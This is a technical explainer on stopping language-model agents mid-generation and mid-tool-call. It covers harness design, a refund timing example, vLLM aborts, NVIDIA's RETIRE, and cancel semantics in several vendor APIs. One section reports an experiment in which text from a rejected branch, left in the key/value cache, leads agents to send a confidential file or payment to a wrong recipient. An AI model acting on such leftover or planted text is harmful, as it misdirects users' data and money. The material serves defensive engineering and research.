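# Interrupting language-model agents during generation and tool calls

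## How an agent run works and where a stop can land

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, acting on files, databases and other systems. The model itself only produces text. A second program, called the harness, sends requests to the model, runs the tools it calls and stores the conversation.

People and programs interrupt agents for ordinary reasons. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, a manual page for one agent framework, lists a Stop button, a timeout and a client that disconnects. The effect of an interruption depends on what the agent is doing at the time. If it is writing a paragraph, a few words are lost, but if it is making a payment, the money may already have moved without any record in the stored conversation.

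### From request to result

A run is everything the agent does between receiving a task and handing control back. Each step in a run consists of one request to the model and any tool calls that follow from the reply. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this cycle for the Claude models. The harness sends the model the conversation and a list of available tools. The model replies either with an answer, which ends the run, or with one or more tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and fill in its arguments. The harness runs the tools, adds their results to the conversation and sends everything back. It repeats this as long as the replies carry the stop reason `tool_use`. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for the GPT models. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a single run can include hundreds of tool calls.

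The transcript is the stored conversation, and the next request includes all of it. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that a tool failure reaches the model only as text in that transcript. The same is true of a stop, so unless the harness writes it into the transcript, the model's next reply will be based on a conversation with no record of the stop.

Here is a tool call for a refund, with made-up values, in the format of Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*:

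```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_7",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": { "order": "A-1001", "amount_usd": 40 }
}
```

And here is the tool result that answers it:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "call_7",
  "content": "Refund of $40.00 issued."
}
```

The call id, `call_7`, links the tool call to its result. OpenAI's current format links them the same way but names the parts `function_call`, `function_call_output` and `call_id`. The id is useful when one reply contains several calls, because they can run in parallel and finish in any order. A call with no matching result is an unanswered tool call, which strict APIs reject.

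Replies usually stream, meaning the server sends them in small pieces while the model is still producing them. According to Anthropic's *Streaming messages*, a stream starts with an opening event, followed by the content blocks, each with a start event, a series of fragments and a stop event. The reason the reply ended comes near the end of the stream. A person can read text fragments as they arrive, but a tool call's arguments arrive as fragments of JSON (the notation used above), which the harness can rely on only after the block's stop event.

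### What a stop has to reach

When someone presses Stop, three things may be running: the model's computation, the harness's loop and a tool. The computation happens on a server, often another company's, which the harness reaches over a network connection. The loop is ordinary code that runs wherever the harness runs. The tool could be almost anywhere. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of the design decisions behind such programs, describes some tools that run as child processes (separate programs that the harness starts) and others that run inside the harness itself. A refund tool is likely to be a short piece of code that sends a request to a payment company. Anthropic also runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, where one request can set off several searches before the harness receives any reply.

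Stopping the model's reply, the agent loop or a running tool does not stop the other two. If only the reply ends, the loop may treat the interruption as a network fault and resend the request. Joshi's list of known bugs includes stops that a harness handles as failures. Even if the loop also ends, a tool that has already started can keep running.

Programmers also use "cancel" for two different things, as Toub (2012) explains in *How do I cancel non-cancelable async operations?* They may mean requesting that an operation end, or merely no longer waiting for it, in which case it may keep running for quite some time. A harness can do both, but if it only stops waiting and reports that it requested a stop, the report to the user is false.

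Running code can be stopped cooperatively or by force. In cooperative cancellation, the requester sets a signal, and the running code has to notice it and end itself. Microsoft's *Cancellation in Managed Threads* makes explicit that nothing forces the code to comply. Code that does comply can clean up first, but code that never checks runs to its end. In Strands Agents, this happens to a tool that neither checks for the signal nor passes it to something that does. The harness in *Agentao* (2026) likewise sends its cancellation signal only to tools that support one. Forced cancellation ends the process from outside. On Linux the signal SIGKILL does this, and according to Debian's manual page a program cannot catch, block or ignore it. However, the target has no warning and may leave shared data half updated, which is why Microsoft's *.NET 4 Cancellation Framework* (2009) strongly discourages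 forced cancellation. Killing an agent's process also does not call back a request it has already sent to another machine.

### An invented example: the $40 refund

Suppose an agent must refund a customer $40 and then email them to confirm it. The example and its times are invented.

The model's text announcing the refund streams in from 0 to 3.0 s, followed by the arguments of the tool call until 3.6 s. The harness starts the refund tool at 3.7 s, and the tool sends its request to the payment service, which commits the refund at 4.2 s. The result reaches the harness at 4.9 s. At 5.0 s the harness sends the next request to the model, which would then call the email tool.

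The important time is 4.2 s. An effect is a change that a tool makes outside the agent, and its commit point is the moment after which the tool can no longer undo the effect by itself. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) gives the examples of an email handed off for delivery and a request that captures a payment. Computation before the commit point does not count as an effect. A later $40 charge to the customer would be a second effect, and both would appear on the customer's statement.

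Here is what a stop finds at six different moments, before anyone does anything about it:

| Stop at | What the transcript holds | What has happened in the world | What the harness knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | The task and, if the harness keeps it, part of the model's text | Nothing | No tool call has arrived, so no tool has run |
| 3.3 s | The task, the finished text and at most a fragment of a tool call | Nothing | The call is incomplete and no tool has run |
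| 3.65 s | The task, the text and a complete tool call with no result | Nothing | The tool has not started |
| 4.0 s | The task, the text and a complete tool call with no result | No refund yet, but the request is on its way | The tool has started; the outcome is unknown |
| 4.5 s | The task, the text and a complete tool call with no result | The payment service has made the refund | The tool has started; the outcome is unknown |
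| 4.95 s | The task, the text, the tool call and its result | The payment service has made the refund; the customer has no email | The refund succeeded and the email tool has not run |

A stop at 2.0 s leaves half a paragraph, and the only decision is what to do with it. Strands Agents discards it. A harness could instead keep it and have the model continue. For recent Claude models, Anthropic suggests doing this with a new user message that quotes the partial reply and asks for the rest.

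The stop at 3.3 s is just as harmless if the harness discards the unfinished tool call. According to Anthropic's guidance, tool calls, unlike text, cannot be partially recovered. The danger is software that tries to recover them anyway. If the stream breaks off after the 4 in `"amount_usd": 40`, a parser that adds the missing bracket produces a valid call for a $4 refund, which the model never made. Joshi's list of cases a harness should test for includes a half-written call that runs after a reply is cut off.

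At 3.65 s the harness has a complete call and a twentieth of a second left to keep it from running. Whether it can do so depends on where it checks for the stop. Joshi compares checking once per step, which adds little overhead but can let a tool run after the stop, with checking before every tool start and every new request. With one check per step, a person could press Stop before the refund tool starts and the refund could still go out. Strands Agents checks before tool execution, skips the pending call and adds an error result in its place. The harness writes this result, not the tool, and here it can truthfully record that the tool did not run.

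The stop at 4.95 s is the easiest to handle because the model's reply is complete, the tool call has returned its result, and the agent has not sent the next request. This is a safe point, a place where the run can stop without cutting off a model reply or a tool call. Some frameworks save a checkpoint (a copy of the run's state from which it can resume) at such points. The task is only half done, since the customer still has no email, but it is clear which steps are finished.

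All of this assumes the harness keeps running after the stop. If it crashes, it loses whatever it held only in memory, including whether the tool had started. Joshi's rule is to log a call with side effects before starting its tool. That guarantees a record of the call, but a logged call with no result doesn't show whether the harness crashed at 3.65 s, 4.0 s or 4.5 s. In the harness Joshi built, even a call that never started is labeled "outcome unknown" after a crash.

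### Why 4.0 and 4.5 seconds look the same

Two of the table's columns are identical for 4.0 s and 4.5 s because in both cases the harness started the tool at 3.7 s and has received nothing since. The refund happens on the payment company's computers at 4.2 s, but the harness receives no sign of it until the result arrives at 4.9 s. A harness that stops waiting at either time misses that result.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) calls two hidden states of the world observation-equivalent if they give the same response with the same probability, and if every look-up made before the effect becomes visible returns the same answer in both. When a request times out, the service may never have executed it, may have executed it and lost the reply, or may still be executing it. These three states are observation-equivalent. A stop that ends the wait leaves the harness with the same ambiguity.

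Under Khan's standard for cancellation, no further effect of the run may occur after the caller has observed the stop. Suppose a refund goes through at 4.2 s. It is a late effect, and breaches the standard, if the harness reported "stopped" at 4.0 s, but not if the harness reports it at 4.5 s. The harness's own records don't show which case occurred.

The harness can check the payment service for an existing refund before retrying. After a stop at 4.5 s, this works if the service lists new refunds immediately, because the harness finds the $40 refund and doesn't send another. But after a stop at 4.0 s, the harness might check at 4.1 s, find no refund, and send a second request. The first refund then goes through at 4.2 s and the second a little later, so the customer receives $80.

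Li proves that checking whether a request went through cannot remove the problem in general. A payment request that cannot carry any protection against repeats may have been lost by the network, or it may only be slow. Any procedure that reliably finishes the job when the request is lost must at some point send it again. If the request is slow enough, every look-up until then returns the same answer as if it had been lost, so the procedure sends it again and pays twice. The harness could avoid this if it knew the longest time a request can stay in progress, though few services publish that limit. It would wait that long, plus any delay before the service's listing is up to date, and then check.

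Li also measured how often models make this mistake, using six simulated services and a ledger of every committed effect. The test covered nine recent models and 25,930 episodes. Models started from the same observation whether the service had acted and only its reply was lost (as at 4.5 s) or the original request was still in progress (as at 4.0 s). Under instructions to act exactly once, the strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes in the first case and 56% in the second. These episodes began with timeouts, not with someone pressing Stop, and the late requests landed 90 simulated seconds after the tool sent them, so the percentages do not carry over directly to a stopped run.

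In *RetryBench*, a test of how models behave after a tool call times out, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) accept two grounds for sending the refund again. One is proof that the first request never ran. The other is an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that repeating the request does not repeat its effect. With a working key, the harness can safely send a second request with the same key without finding out whether the first one ran. When Li changed the simulated services so that every write accepted a key, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second. Liu and colleagues found that the wording of a tool description can be enough to make a model change the key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when a second key was described as an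 "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as a "Candidate recovery key".

A framework can also let a running tool finish before it stops the agent. In Strands Agents, a refund tool that ignores the stop signal runs to completion, and the framework handles the stop after the tool returns. Stops requested at 4.0 s and 4.5 s would then both take effect at about 4.9 s. The person would wait less than a second, and the outcome of the refund would be known. This delay is much harder to accept when the tool takes ten minutes. Even with a fast tool, waiting doesn't help a person who pressed Stop to prevent the refund.

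### What to ask of any stop

The example raises four questions about a real product, protocol or experiment. Does a stop request halt the model's computation, the harness's loop and the running tool, or only some of these? How soon after the request do they stop? What remains in the transcript, in the saved state and in the outside world? What information does the harness then give the model and the person?

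The next action depends on how the last question is answered. After a stop at 4.5 s, "refund cancelled" is false, and a person who reads it may well issue a second refund. "Refund issued" is true, but only a guess, and the same guess at 4.0 s could leave the customer without a refund if the request later fails. Joshi's suggested text for the model, "outcome unknown, check before repeating", is accurate at both times, but it leaves open how long to wait before checking.

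## Aborting a streamed reply: vLLM and NVIDIA's RETIRE

The simplest way to stop a model mid-reply is to close the connection that carries the reply. In the refund example, this is the stop at 2.0 s or 3.3 s. Text stops appearing immediately, but the stop has to pass through several programs before it affects the model's computation. vLLM, which runs language models on GPUs and serves their replies over a network, is a good example because it is open source and researchers at NVIDIA have measured what its ordinary abort leaves unfinished.

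### From the Stop button to the GPU

Many products put their own server between the user's browser and the model. The Stop button closes the browser's connection to that server, which then has to close its own connection to the model. Vercel says the `stop()` function in its AI SDK, a library for building chat and agent products, always ends the stream in the browser. On Vercel's hosting, it ends the request to the model only if the developer has turned on the `supportsCancellation` setting and passes the abort signal to the model call. Otherwise the model may keep writing the reply.

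The stop can also fail at a later step, before it reaches the server. *smg-grpc-client 1.6.0*, a library that connects other programs to vLLM and similar servers, sends an explicit abort request whenever a caller drops a stream early. According to the comments in its code, the server would otherwise get no signal to stop scheduling the work.

If the client connects to vLLM directly, the API server has to detect the disconnect. vLLM runs two tasks side by side, one that handles the request and one that listens for a disconnect, and whichever finishes first cancels the other. For a streamed reply, the object that sends the reply listens for the disconnect instead. The abort then goes to the scheduler, which chooses what the GPU works on next. The scheduler removes the request from its queue with the same method it uses when a reply reaches a stop string (text that marks where the reply should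 end). From then on, the GPU receives no new work for that request.

The scheduler cannot cancel work that the GPU has already started, so an abort has to wait for the current step to finish. The wait is short while the model is writing its reply, because it writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can be longer during prefill, the earlier phase in which the model reads the prompt in chunks that can contain thousands of tokens. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, NVIDIA, October 2026) reports measured waits of 0.7 s for a chunk of about 4,000 tokens and 3.9 s for one of about 16,000.

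Tokens that the model has already produced are a separate problem, because they sit in queues between the GPU, the engine and the API server. In 18 trials of vLLM's ordinary abort, Zhang and colleagues counted 170 tokens that left those queues afterwards, or about nine per trial. A client that has closed its connection receives none of them, but a program that sends the abort separately and keeps reading, such as a relay that serves several users, still receives them. Nine extra tokens matter little in a paragraph of text, but in the refund example they could complete the tool call after a stop at 3.3 s.

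Monitoring may not reveal that a cancellation failed. NVIDIA's Dynamo, a system for serving models across many machines, counts the cancellation signals each worker receives. Cancellation in Dynamo is cooperative, so an engine can finish the reply despite the signal, and the count still includes that signal.

### Whether the bill stops

OpenAI tells developers to cancel an ordinary response by closing the connection. A response started in background mode keeps running after a disconnect, so the client has to cancel it through a separate endpoint.

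OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers, publishes the most explicit list of what happens when a customer closes the connection during a streamed reply. With 24 providers, including OpenAI, Azure, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, processing and billing stop immediately. With another 24, including Google, Amazon Bedrock, Mistral, Groq and Alibaba, the model continues and the customer pays for the complete reply. Customers pay in full for non-streamed requests with any provider. The list covers requests made through OpenRouter, and some of it is out of date, since it still includes OctoAI, which shut down its service in 2024.

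Google's own position is less clear. In *Do I get charged for generated tokens if client disconnects*, a thread on its developer forum, a reply confirms that customers pay for every token the model had already generated, but doesn't address whether the model keeps generating after the client disconnects. Another user asked whether cutting the stream would limit the bill when Gemini gets stuck printing blank lines, and got no direct answer. Microsoft charges for Azure model requests whenever the service has done any processing, even if the request ends in a time-out error, but its rule does not specify how much of the reply is billed.

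A harness may have to estimate the cost of a reply it stopped. Anthropic's streams give the number of input tokens in the opening event but the final count of output tokens only near the end, so a client that closes the connection earlier never receives that count. OpenAI's streams have the same gap. In *Cancelling Stream Does Not Show Usage*, the developer Joao_Abrantes describes cancelling a streamed background response after 20 pieces of text and finding no token count in the reply to the cancellation, the rest of the stream or the stored response. A forum reply in OpenAI's name said that the company still records the usage for billing. After OpenAI announced a fix, Joao_Abrantes ran the test again and the count was still missing.

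### What the client keeps

The client still has whatever arrived before the reply was aborted. *claude-agent 0.2.25*, an unofficial library for the Claude API, stores each kind of content separately: finished blocks, unfinished text, an unfinished reasoning block whose signature may be missing, and the id, name and partial JSON of an unfinished tool call.

With Claude 4.5 and earlier, the client could put the partial text at the start of the model's next message, and the model would continue from there. In the newer method, the client instead quotes the text in a user message that describes the interruption.

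Half-written tool arguments normally fail to parse. If the refund call breaks off at `{"order": "A-1001", "amo`, an ordinary JSON parser safely rejects it. But Anthropic's Python and TypeScript libraries can also supply parsed arguments while they are still arriving. This is useful for showing progress, but it carries the same risk as software that repairs a cut-off call. Current Claude models prepare one whole key and value at a time, so a stream may pause after the order number and before the amount. A cut during that pause can leave a valid object with an order and no amount. If the refund tool defaults to the full amount, running it with that object would refund the whole order.

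Claude's API can stream the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, before the answer. Just before each reasoning block closes, the API sends a signature that it later uses to verify that the block is unaltered, so an interrupted block has no signature. Anthropic requires clients that return reasoning blocks to return them unchanged, and the API rejects a request if the latest reply in it contains an altered block. If a harness saves a partial block as if it were whole, the conversation can fail on every retry, because each retry sends the same block again. The harness should drop the partial block instead. Under some display settings, the API streams no reasoning text, so the interrupted block is empty however long the model had been reasoning.

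### The key/value cache

The server also has work worth keeping after a stop. Suppose a coding agent has sent the model a large part of a code repository and a plan to change an API. While the model is still processing this input, the user asks the agent to leave the API alone and change only the code behind it. The old plan is now useless, but the new request begins with the same repository files, and the server has already processed much of that text.

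The server stores that work in the key/value cache. The model computes sets of numbers called keys and values for each token, and uses them again when it processes later tokens. The server keeps them in GPU memory so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. A token's keys and values depend on all the text before it, so two requests can share them only up to the first point where their texts differ. An agent's requests usually share a long beginning, because each one contains the transcript so far.

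vLLM's prefix caching reuses such a shared beginning if it is still in memory when the next request arrives. After an abort nothing guarantees that it will be, because other users' requests may have taken the space.

### Requests and versions in RETIRE

RETIRE, which Zhang and colleagues built in vLLM 0.13.0, is meant to cut off the old plan's output at once while saving the part of the cache that the new plan can use. An ordinary abort handles both the output and the cache at the level of the request. This works poorly because a request may hold memory and have work on the GPU for some time after its output is unwanted, and the new plan may need some of the cache stored in that memory.

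RETIRE therefore assigns resources, such as GPU memory and a place in the schedule, to requests and authority to versions. Authority is permission to publish output and to store results that later work will use. The harness groups the requests that belong to one plan into a scope, and each scope has one current version number. Every request, piece of output, model step and memory transfer is labeled with its scope and version number. The server compares that number with the current one at several points, the last being when the client's side takes the output from the queue. Output from an old version fails the comparison even if the model produced it before the abort.

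To replace a plan, the harness sends the server the revised prompt and the new version number. The changeover then has five stages:

1. ADVANCE makes the new version current. From this moment the server rejects queued output and new cache entries from the old one.
2. FENCE winds down the old computation. The server starts no more work for the old version, and the work in progress ends at the next boundary in the model's computation where it can stop. RETIRE adds extra checks inside long steps so that such a boundary comes sooner. Each GPU worker then confirms how much of the cache it has finished writing.
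3. ALIGN selects the part of the cache that the replacement can use. It takes the longest beginning that the old and new prompts share token for token, and shortens it to what every worker has finished. It also checks that the model settings and the customer are the same.
4. RESUME starts the replacement, which uses the shared part of the cache where it already lies in memory and computes only the rest.
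5. RECLAIM frees the old request's remaining memory in the background, so the replacement does not wait for the cleanup.

If ALIGN finds nothing it can safely reuse, the replacement starts from an empty cache. If the user sends Stop without a new instruction, there is no replacement, so the only benefit is that the old work ends sooner.

### What the NVIDIA team measured

RETIRE blocked all the late tokens that vLLM's ordinary abort had delivered. It also shortened the wait for old work to end. In one test with a long prefill, the time until the replacement could take over fell from 3.21 s with ordinary vLLM to 0.13 s with RETIRE. The complete changeover, including the replacement's own computation, fell from 14.6 s to 9.86 s.

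In paired trials, RETIRE reduced the time from the switch to the replacement's first token by a median of 17.1% compared with an ordinary abort. The median times were 951 ms with RETIRE and 1,127 ms without it. Stopping the old work faster reduced the time by 5.6% when the team tested it alone, and keeping the cache reduced it by 10.3%. The prompt was 8,192 tokens long, the old and new versions shared 90% of it, and the replacement arrived 1.1 s into the prefill.

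This comparison favours RETIRE, because after the ordinary abort the replacement started from an empty cache. When Zhang and colleagues allowed vLLM to use its own prefix caching, sent the replacement immediately and left plenty of memory free, RETIRE was 1–2% slower. Its advantage returned when other requests filled the memory between the abort and the replacement. In the most favourable of these tests, on an H100 GPU, the replacement produced its first token 6.87 times as fast as with vLLM's prefix caching, but timing began only after the other requests had finished. Measured from the abort, the changeover was 1.19 times as fast. The cache-saving half of RETIRE is therefore useful mainly on a busy server. RETIRE's additional checks slow generation by about 1% when there are no interruptions.

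The team also replayed real interruptions from a month of a coding agent's records, which contained 751 cases where a new task followed an aborted turn in the same thread within an hour. The replay used the busiest 120 seconds, which had 24 replacements in three threads. Many of these arrived before the previous version had cleared. A final version is the last in a chain of replacements, the one whose answer the user is still waiting for.

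| Result of the replay | Ordinary abort | RETIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Final versions that made progress | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Obsolete tokens delivered | 40,499 | 0 |
| Current tokens delivered per second | 9.77 | 54.0 |
| Median wait for a final version's first token | 87.0 s, among the three that produced any | 0.4 s |

The replay took only the timing of the interruptions from the records. The team gave each version its own 8,192-token prompt, with no shared beginning, so that cache reuse could not affect the result. The replay also covered the two busiest minutes of the month, which contain 3% of that month's interruptions. It is a stress test and doesn't show how often users of that coding agent were left waiting.

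The table shows that an ordinary abort let through an average of nearly 1,700 late tokens per replacement in the replay, which is hard to reconcile with about nine in the earlier trials. Up to 22 abandoned replies were running at the same time, so the aborts had evidently failed to end them promptly. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why. Until someone does, the 3 of 9 should be treated as a result for this set-up, not as vLLM's usual behaviour.

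RETIRE leaves tools and other external actions to the harness. In the refund example, it could help with a stop at 3.3 s by keeping the rest of the tool call from reaching the harness. With a stop at 4.0 s, it would not affect the refund request, which has already left the harness by then.

### When the cache keeps what the transcript has lost

ALIGN compares the old and new prompts before it reuses anything. Some programs skip that comparison and keep the cache from the previous turn, giving the model only the newest message, which is faster than processing the transcript again. If such a program deletes an abandoned branch from the transcript but not from the cache, the model's next reply still depends on the deleted text.

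*Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, August 2026) tested whether this can change what an agent does. A simulated agent had to deliver a confidential file to the only recipient its instructions approved, `finance-desk`. During a branch that the application later rejected, the agent read a document, tool result or user message that named a different recipient, `red-canary`. The application removed the branch from the transcript, then told the agent to choose a recipient and deliver the file.

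At that moment the model received the same new tokens in both arms of the experiment, and `red-canary` was not among them. Only the cache differed. In one arm it was left over from the rejected branch, and in the other the program had rebuilt it from the cleaned transcript. The test covered seven open-weight models, the three sources of the false name and three strengths of wording, which makes 63 cells. The agent sent the file to the wrong recipient in 25 cells with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache.

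The old cache led to the wrong recipient in the same 25 cells as leaving the rejected text in the prompt. But with the old cache, a developer who read the transcript would find no trace of the cause. Zhang and Yang also checked whether the cache's greater length could be responsible. When they replaced the tokens of the false name with neutral ones and left the length and every other position unchanged, all 25 failures disappeared.

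Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B each failed in all nine of their cells, Granite-3.3-8B in six and Qwen2.5-14B in one, while the other three models never failed. The largest model had 36 billion parameters, so the total of 25 failures in 63 cells does not predict how often a current frontier model would fail. Even when the false text only stated the recipient neutrally, without giving an order, it was enough in 7 of 21 cells. When the team tested payments instead of file delivery on the four models that had failed, the old cache changed the outcome in 28 of 36 cells.

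Telling the model to ignore anything from a rejected branch helped only partly. Across five of the models it reduced the failures from 25 to 14 out of 45, and GLM-4-9B still failed every time. This makes sense, because nothing in the cache marks the text as rejected. Repairing the cache itself worked in every condition tested, whether by rebuilding it from the transcript, cutting it back to its length before the branch, or restoring a copy saved at that point. Rolling back the transcript alone is not enough, and Zhang and Yang found the same leak when they used LangGraph's rollback feature but kept the cache.

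The tests used rejected documents, tool results and user messages, but a half-finished reply that the harness discards after a stop would also remain in a retained cache. The risk is limited to programs that carry the cache forward themselves, as ordinary multi-turn code written with Hugging Face's Transformers library does. vLLM and SGLang, another widely used model server, look up cached text by the content of the incoming request. An abandoned branch may stay in their memory for a while, but a request that omits it cannot match it, so a harness that sends the full cleaned transcript at every step avoids the problem. Zhang and Yang list commercial providers' internal caches as unknown because they could not observe how those caches are managed.

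## Cancelling a background response through OpenAI's API

A response in OpenAI's background mode is designed to keep running after the client disconnects. Reasoning models can take several minutes on a hard problem, and a brief network fault could otherwise lose all of that work. The client can collect the result later, but it must send a separate cancel request to stop the response.

Abandoning a background response without cancelling it can be expensive. In *Best practices for handling long queue times with OpenAI's responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user whose jobs had queued for more than 45 minutes asks whether to abandon and resubmit them, but worries that the abandoned copies may still finish and be billed. Another thread, *Background mode requests stuck in 'in_progress' for 30+ minutes*, describes requests to GPT-5.6 models that ran for over half an hour when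 the same prompt normally took two or three minutes. A client can't tell whether such a response is stuck or slow, so it needs a way to cancel the old one before paying for a new one.

### From creation to a final status

The client creates the response with the `background` setting turned on and receives an id for it. The response starts as `queued` or `in_progress`. The client then polls (checks the status every second or two) until the response reaches one of four final statuses: `completed`, `failed`, `incomplete` (for example, because the reply reached its length limit) or `cancelled`.

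A background response can also stream. OpenAI numbers the events in the stream, so a client that loses its connection can reconnect and ask for everything after the last number it saved. The harness should save the response's id as soon as the stream opens, because the cancel request has to include it.

### What a cancel returns

According to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, the cancel endpoint works only for responses created in background mode. Cancelling the same response a second time returns the final response object, so a client can safely retry a cancel request that timed out.

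The example reply in OpenAI's reference has the status `cancelled` and contains the three lines of a poem that the model wrote before the cancellation. The message containing those lines still has the status `in_progress`, so a client that waits for the message to finish could wait forever. The client should check the status of the whole response instead. The token count is empty, as it was when Joao_Abrantes cancelled real responses.

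A client that follows the stream gets even less information. When Joao_Abrantes repeated the test, the stream sent its usual events for the end of a piece of text and the end of an output item, then closed without sending an event to show whether the whole response had completed or been cancelled. A client that relies on the item's "done" event would save the truncated text as a finished message.

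That test covered only text, so it doesn't show whether a half-written tool call also gets a "done" event. This matters because some harnesses run a tool call as soon as that event arrives, as does the sample code in *Multi-agent*, OpenAI's guide to running several agents inside one response.

OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers and add each response's output to it automatically. The cancel reference doesn't specify whether this includes partial output from a cancelled response. A harness that relies on the stored conversation should read it back after a cancel to check what the model will receive at the next step.

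### A cancel that arrives too late

Suppose the refund example runs in background mode. The person presses Stop at 3.5 s, and the cancel request takes 0.2 s to reach OpenAI. The model finishes the refund call at 3.6 s, so the response has already completed when the request arrives.

OpenAI documents what a second cancel request returns, but not what a first one returns if the response has already completed. The client should handle either an error or a completed response. Even if the request succeeds, the client has to check the status before reporting the response as cancelled.

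The more serious problem is in the harness. Its polling loop checks the status at 4.0 s, receives `completed` along with a valid refund call, and runs the refund tool half a second after the person pressed Stop. To prevent this, the harness can record the stop before it sends the cancel request, and check that record before it starts any tool. This blocks the refund even if the response completes before the cancel request reaches the server.

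OpenAI documents a similar race in its multi-agent beta, where a harness can send a tool result into a response that is still running. If the response completes before the result arrives, the server returns the error `response_already_completed` and the rejected result, which the harness can resend in a new request. OpenAI doesn't describe a similar procedure for a cancel request that arrives after the response has completed.

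### One report of a cancelled response that completed

In *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Jha (2025) reports cancelling a GPT-4.1 response within a second of starting it. Jha was using the model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, with a prompt expected to use 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. A status check returned `cancelled`, but a few minutes later the same check returned `completed`, with the full reply. Under OpenAI's guide this shouldn't happen, because `cancelled` is a final status.

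The only answer came the next day from Amira Bedhiafi, a volunteer moderator. Bedhiafi called the behaviour a known limitation on both OpenAI's own platform and Azure, and said that a job may run to its end if a server has already started it. Bedhiafi cited no documentation, and the thread contains no official confirmation or fix. The hardware does not force a job to finish, since vLLM can drop a request between steps.

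This is one user's report from July 2025, and it concerns Azure. In Joao_Abrantes's first test, on OpenAI's own API, the status was `cancelled` both in the reply to the cancel and in a look-up straight afterwards. That look-up was too early to show a change that took minutes. A developer who depends on the status could test this by cancelling a few long responses and checking them again five minutes later. Waiting much longer may not work, because for some projects OpenAI deletes background responses after about ten minutes.

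Bedhiafi advised clients to keep their own list of cancelled jobs and discard any result that arrives for one of them. This is sensible if the result is only text, but if the response used tools on the provider's servers, the result may be the best available record of what those tools did. In that case, it would be safer for the harness to log the result without acting on it.

### Which tools a cancel can reach

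OpenAI's models can use functions, which is OpenAI's term for tools that the developer's program runs. They can also use tools that OpenAI runs, such as web search, and tools on other companies' systems that OpenAI contacts through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools.

If the refund tool is a function, the response completes when the model passes the call to the harness. At 4.0 s and 4.5 s the harness is running the tool and no response is in progress, so the cancel endpoint has nothing to stop. The harness has to stop its own loop and tool, and OpenAI's client-side SDK has separate cancel modes for this.

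If the refund tool is an MCP tool, OpenAI's servers send the request to the payment service while the response is still running. A cancel at 4.0 s would then arrive during the tool call. In its documentation, OpenAI promises only to cancel the model response. It doesn't specify whether it waits for the tool to finish, passes the cancellation on to the payment service, or stops waiting without notifying the service. It also doesn't specify whether the cancelled response includes the unanswered tool call, and the published example contains no tools.

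The harness should therefore treat the refund's outcome as unknown and check with the payment service. The response object has a field for tool usage, but it covers only web searches and image generation, and OpenAI warns that the field may be missing.

A good reason to implement a tool that moves money as a function is that the harness can check for a stop immediately before a refund starts. With an MCP tool, OpenAI's servers start the call, so the harness can make that check only if the developer has required approval for each call.

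### Responses with several agents

In the multi-agent beta, which works with GPT-5.6 models, a main agent can create subagents that work in parallel, three at a time by default. Like the ordinary version, the beta version of OpenAI's *Cancel a response* works only on responses started in background mode.

The cancel request takes the id of a response, so an application can't use it to cancel a single subagent. The models can use an action called `interrupt_agent` to end another agent's current turn and keep its context, but OpenAI runs this action and the application can't. The documentation doesn't specify how quickly a cancel reaches the subagents, or whether their unfinished work appears in the output. The harness may also be running functions that several subagents called, and it has to stop each of these itself.

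### The "cancelling" status in the Assistants API

In OpenAI's older interface for agents, the Assistants API, a run became `cancelling` after a cancel request and `cancelled` once it had ended. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* gives August 26, 2026 as the API's shutdown date. The Responses API, which replaced it, has no `cancelling` status. In a case like Jha's, that label would have been more accurate during the minutes when the model was still working.

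An intermediate status still doesn't show how long the stop will take. OpenAI's Batch API, which processes large sets of requests, has a `cancelling` status too. In *Batch API with o3-deep-research spawning duplicates*, a user reports that four batches stayed in this status for more than 11 hours after the API accepted the cancel request.

### Agent sessions hosted by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

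In a hosted agent session, the provider runs the harness as well as the model. The developer sends tasks and receives events, so a stop request has to reach the agent loop on the provider's computers. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced the public beta of such a service on September 10. Anthropic's *Session event stream* explains how to interrupt the company's Managed Agents, and Google's *Background execution* does the same for the Interactions API, which runs both models and agents.

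| Service | How the client requests a stop | How the client knows it took effect | What happens to a running tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents API | Sends `agent.session.input.cancel` | A `turn.cancelled` event | Not specified |
| Anthropic Managed Agents | Sends `user.interrupt` | The interrupt appears in the stream, normally followed by an idle event | It can delay the interrupt |
| Google Interactions API | Calls a cancel endpoint | The status becomes `cancelled` | Google promises to stop "the running task", without details |

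Anthropic gives the clearest account of timing. The request returns as soon as the interrupt is queued, so the agent may still be running after a successful request. A model reply ends immediately once the agent applies the interrupt, but running tool calls can delay this. Until then, the session stays marked as running and the interrupt has no recorded processing time. A product could use both to show "stopping" and then "stopped" at the right moment.

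It is harder to tell afterwards why the agent stopped. Anthropic's idle event gives the reason `end_turn` whether the agent finished its work or was interrupted. A client that reads only that event could present a half-done task as finished, so it should also look for the interrupt in the stream. OpenAI has separate events for completed, failed and cancelled turns, but warns that a completed turn may contain a tool that failed.

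An Anthropic interrupt can also leave work running. In a session with several agents, it stops all of them unless the client names one, according to Anthropic's API reference. But it doesn't end any workflow runs the agent has open, and these can keep the session running, in which case the idle event may not arrive.

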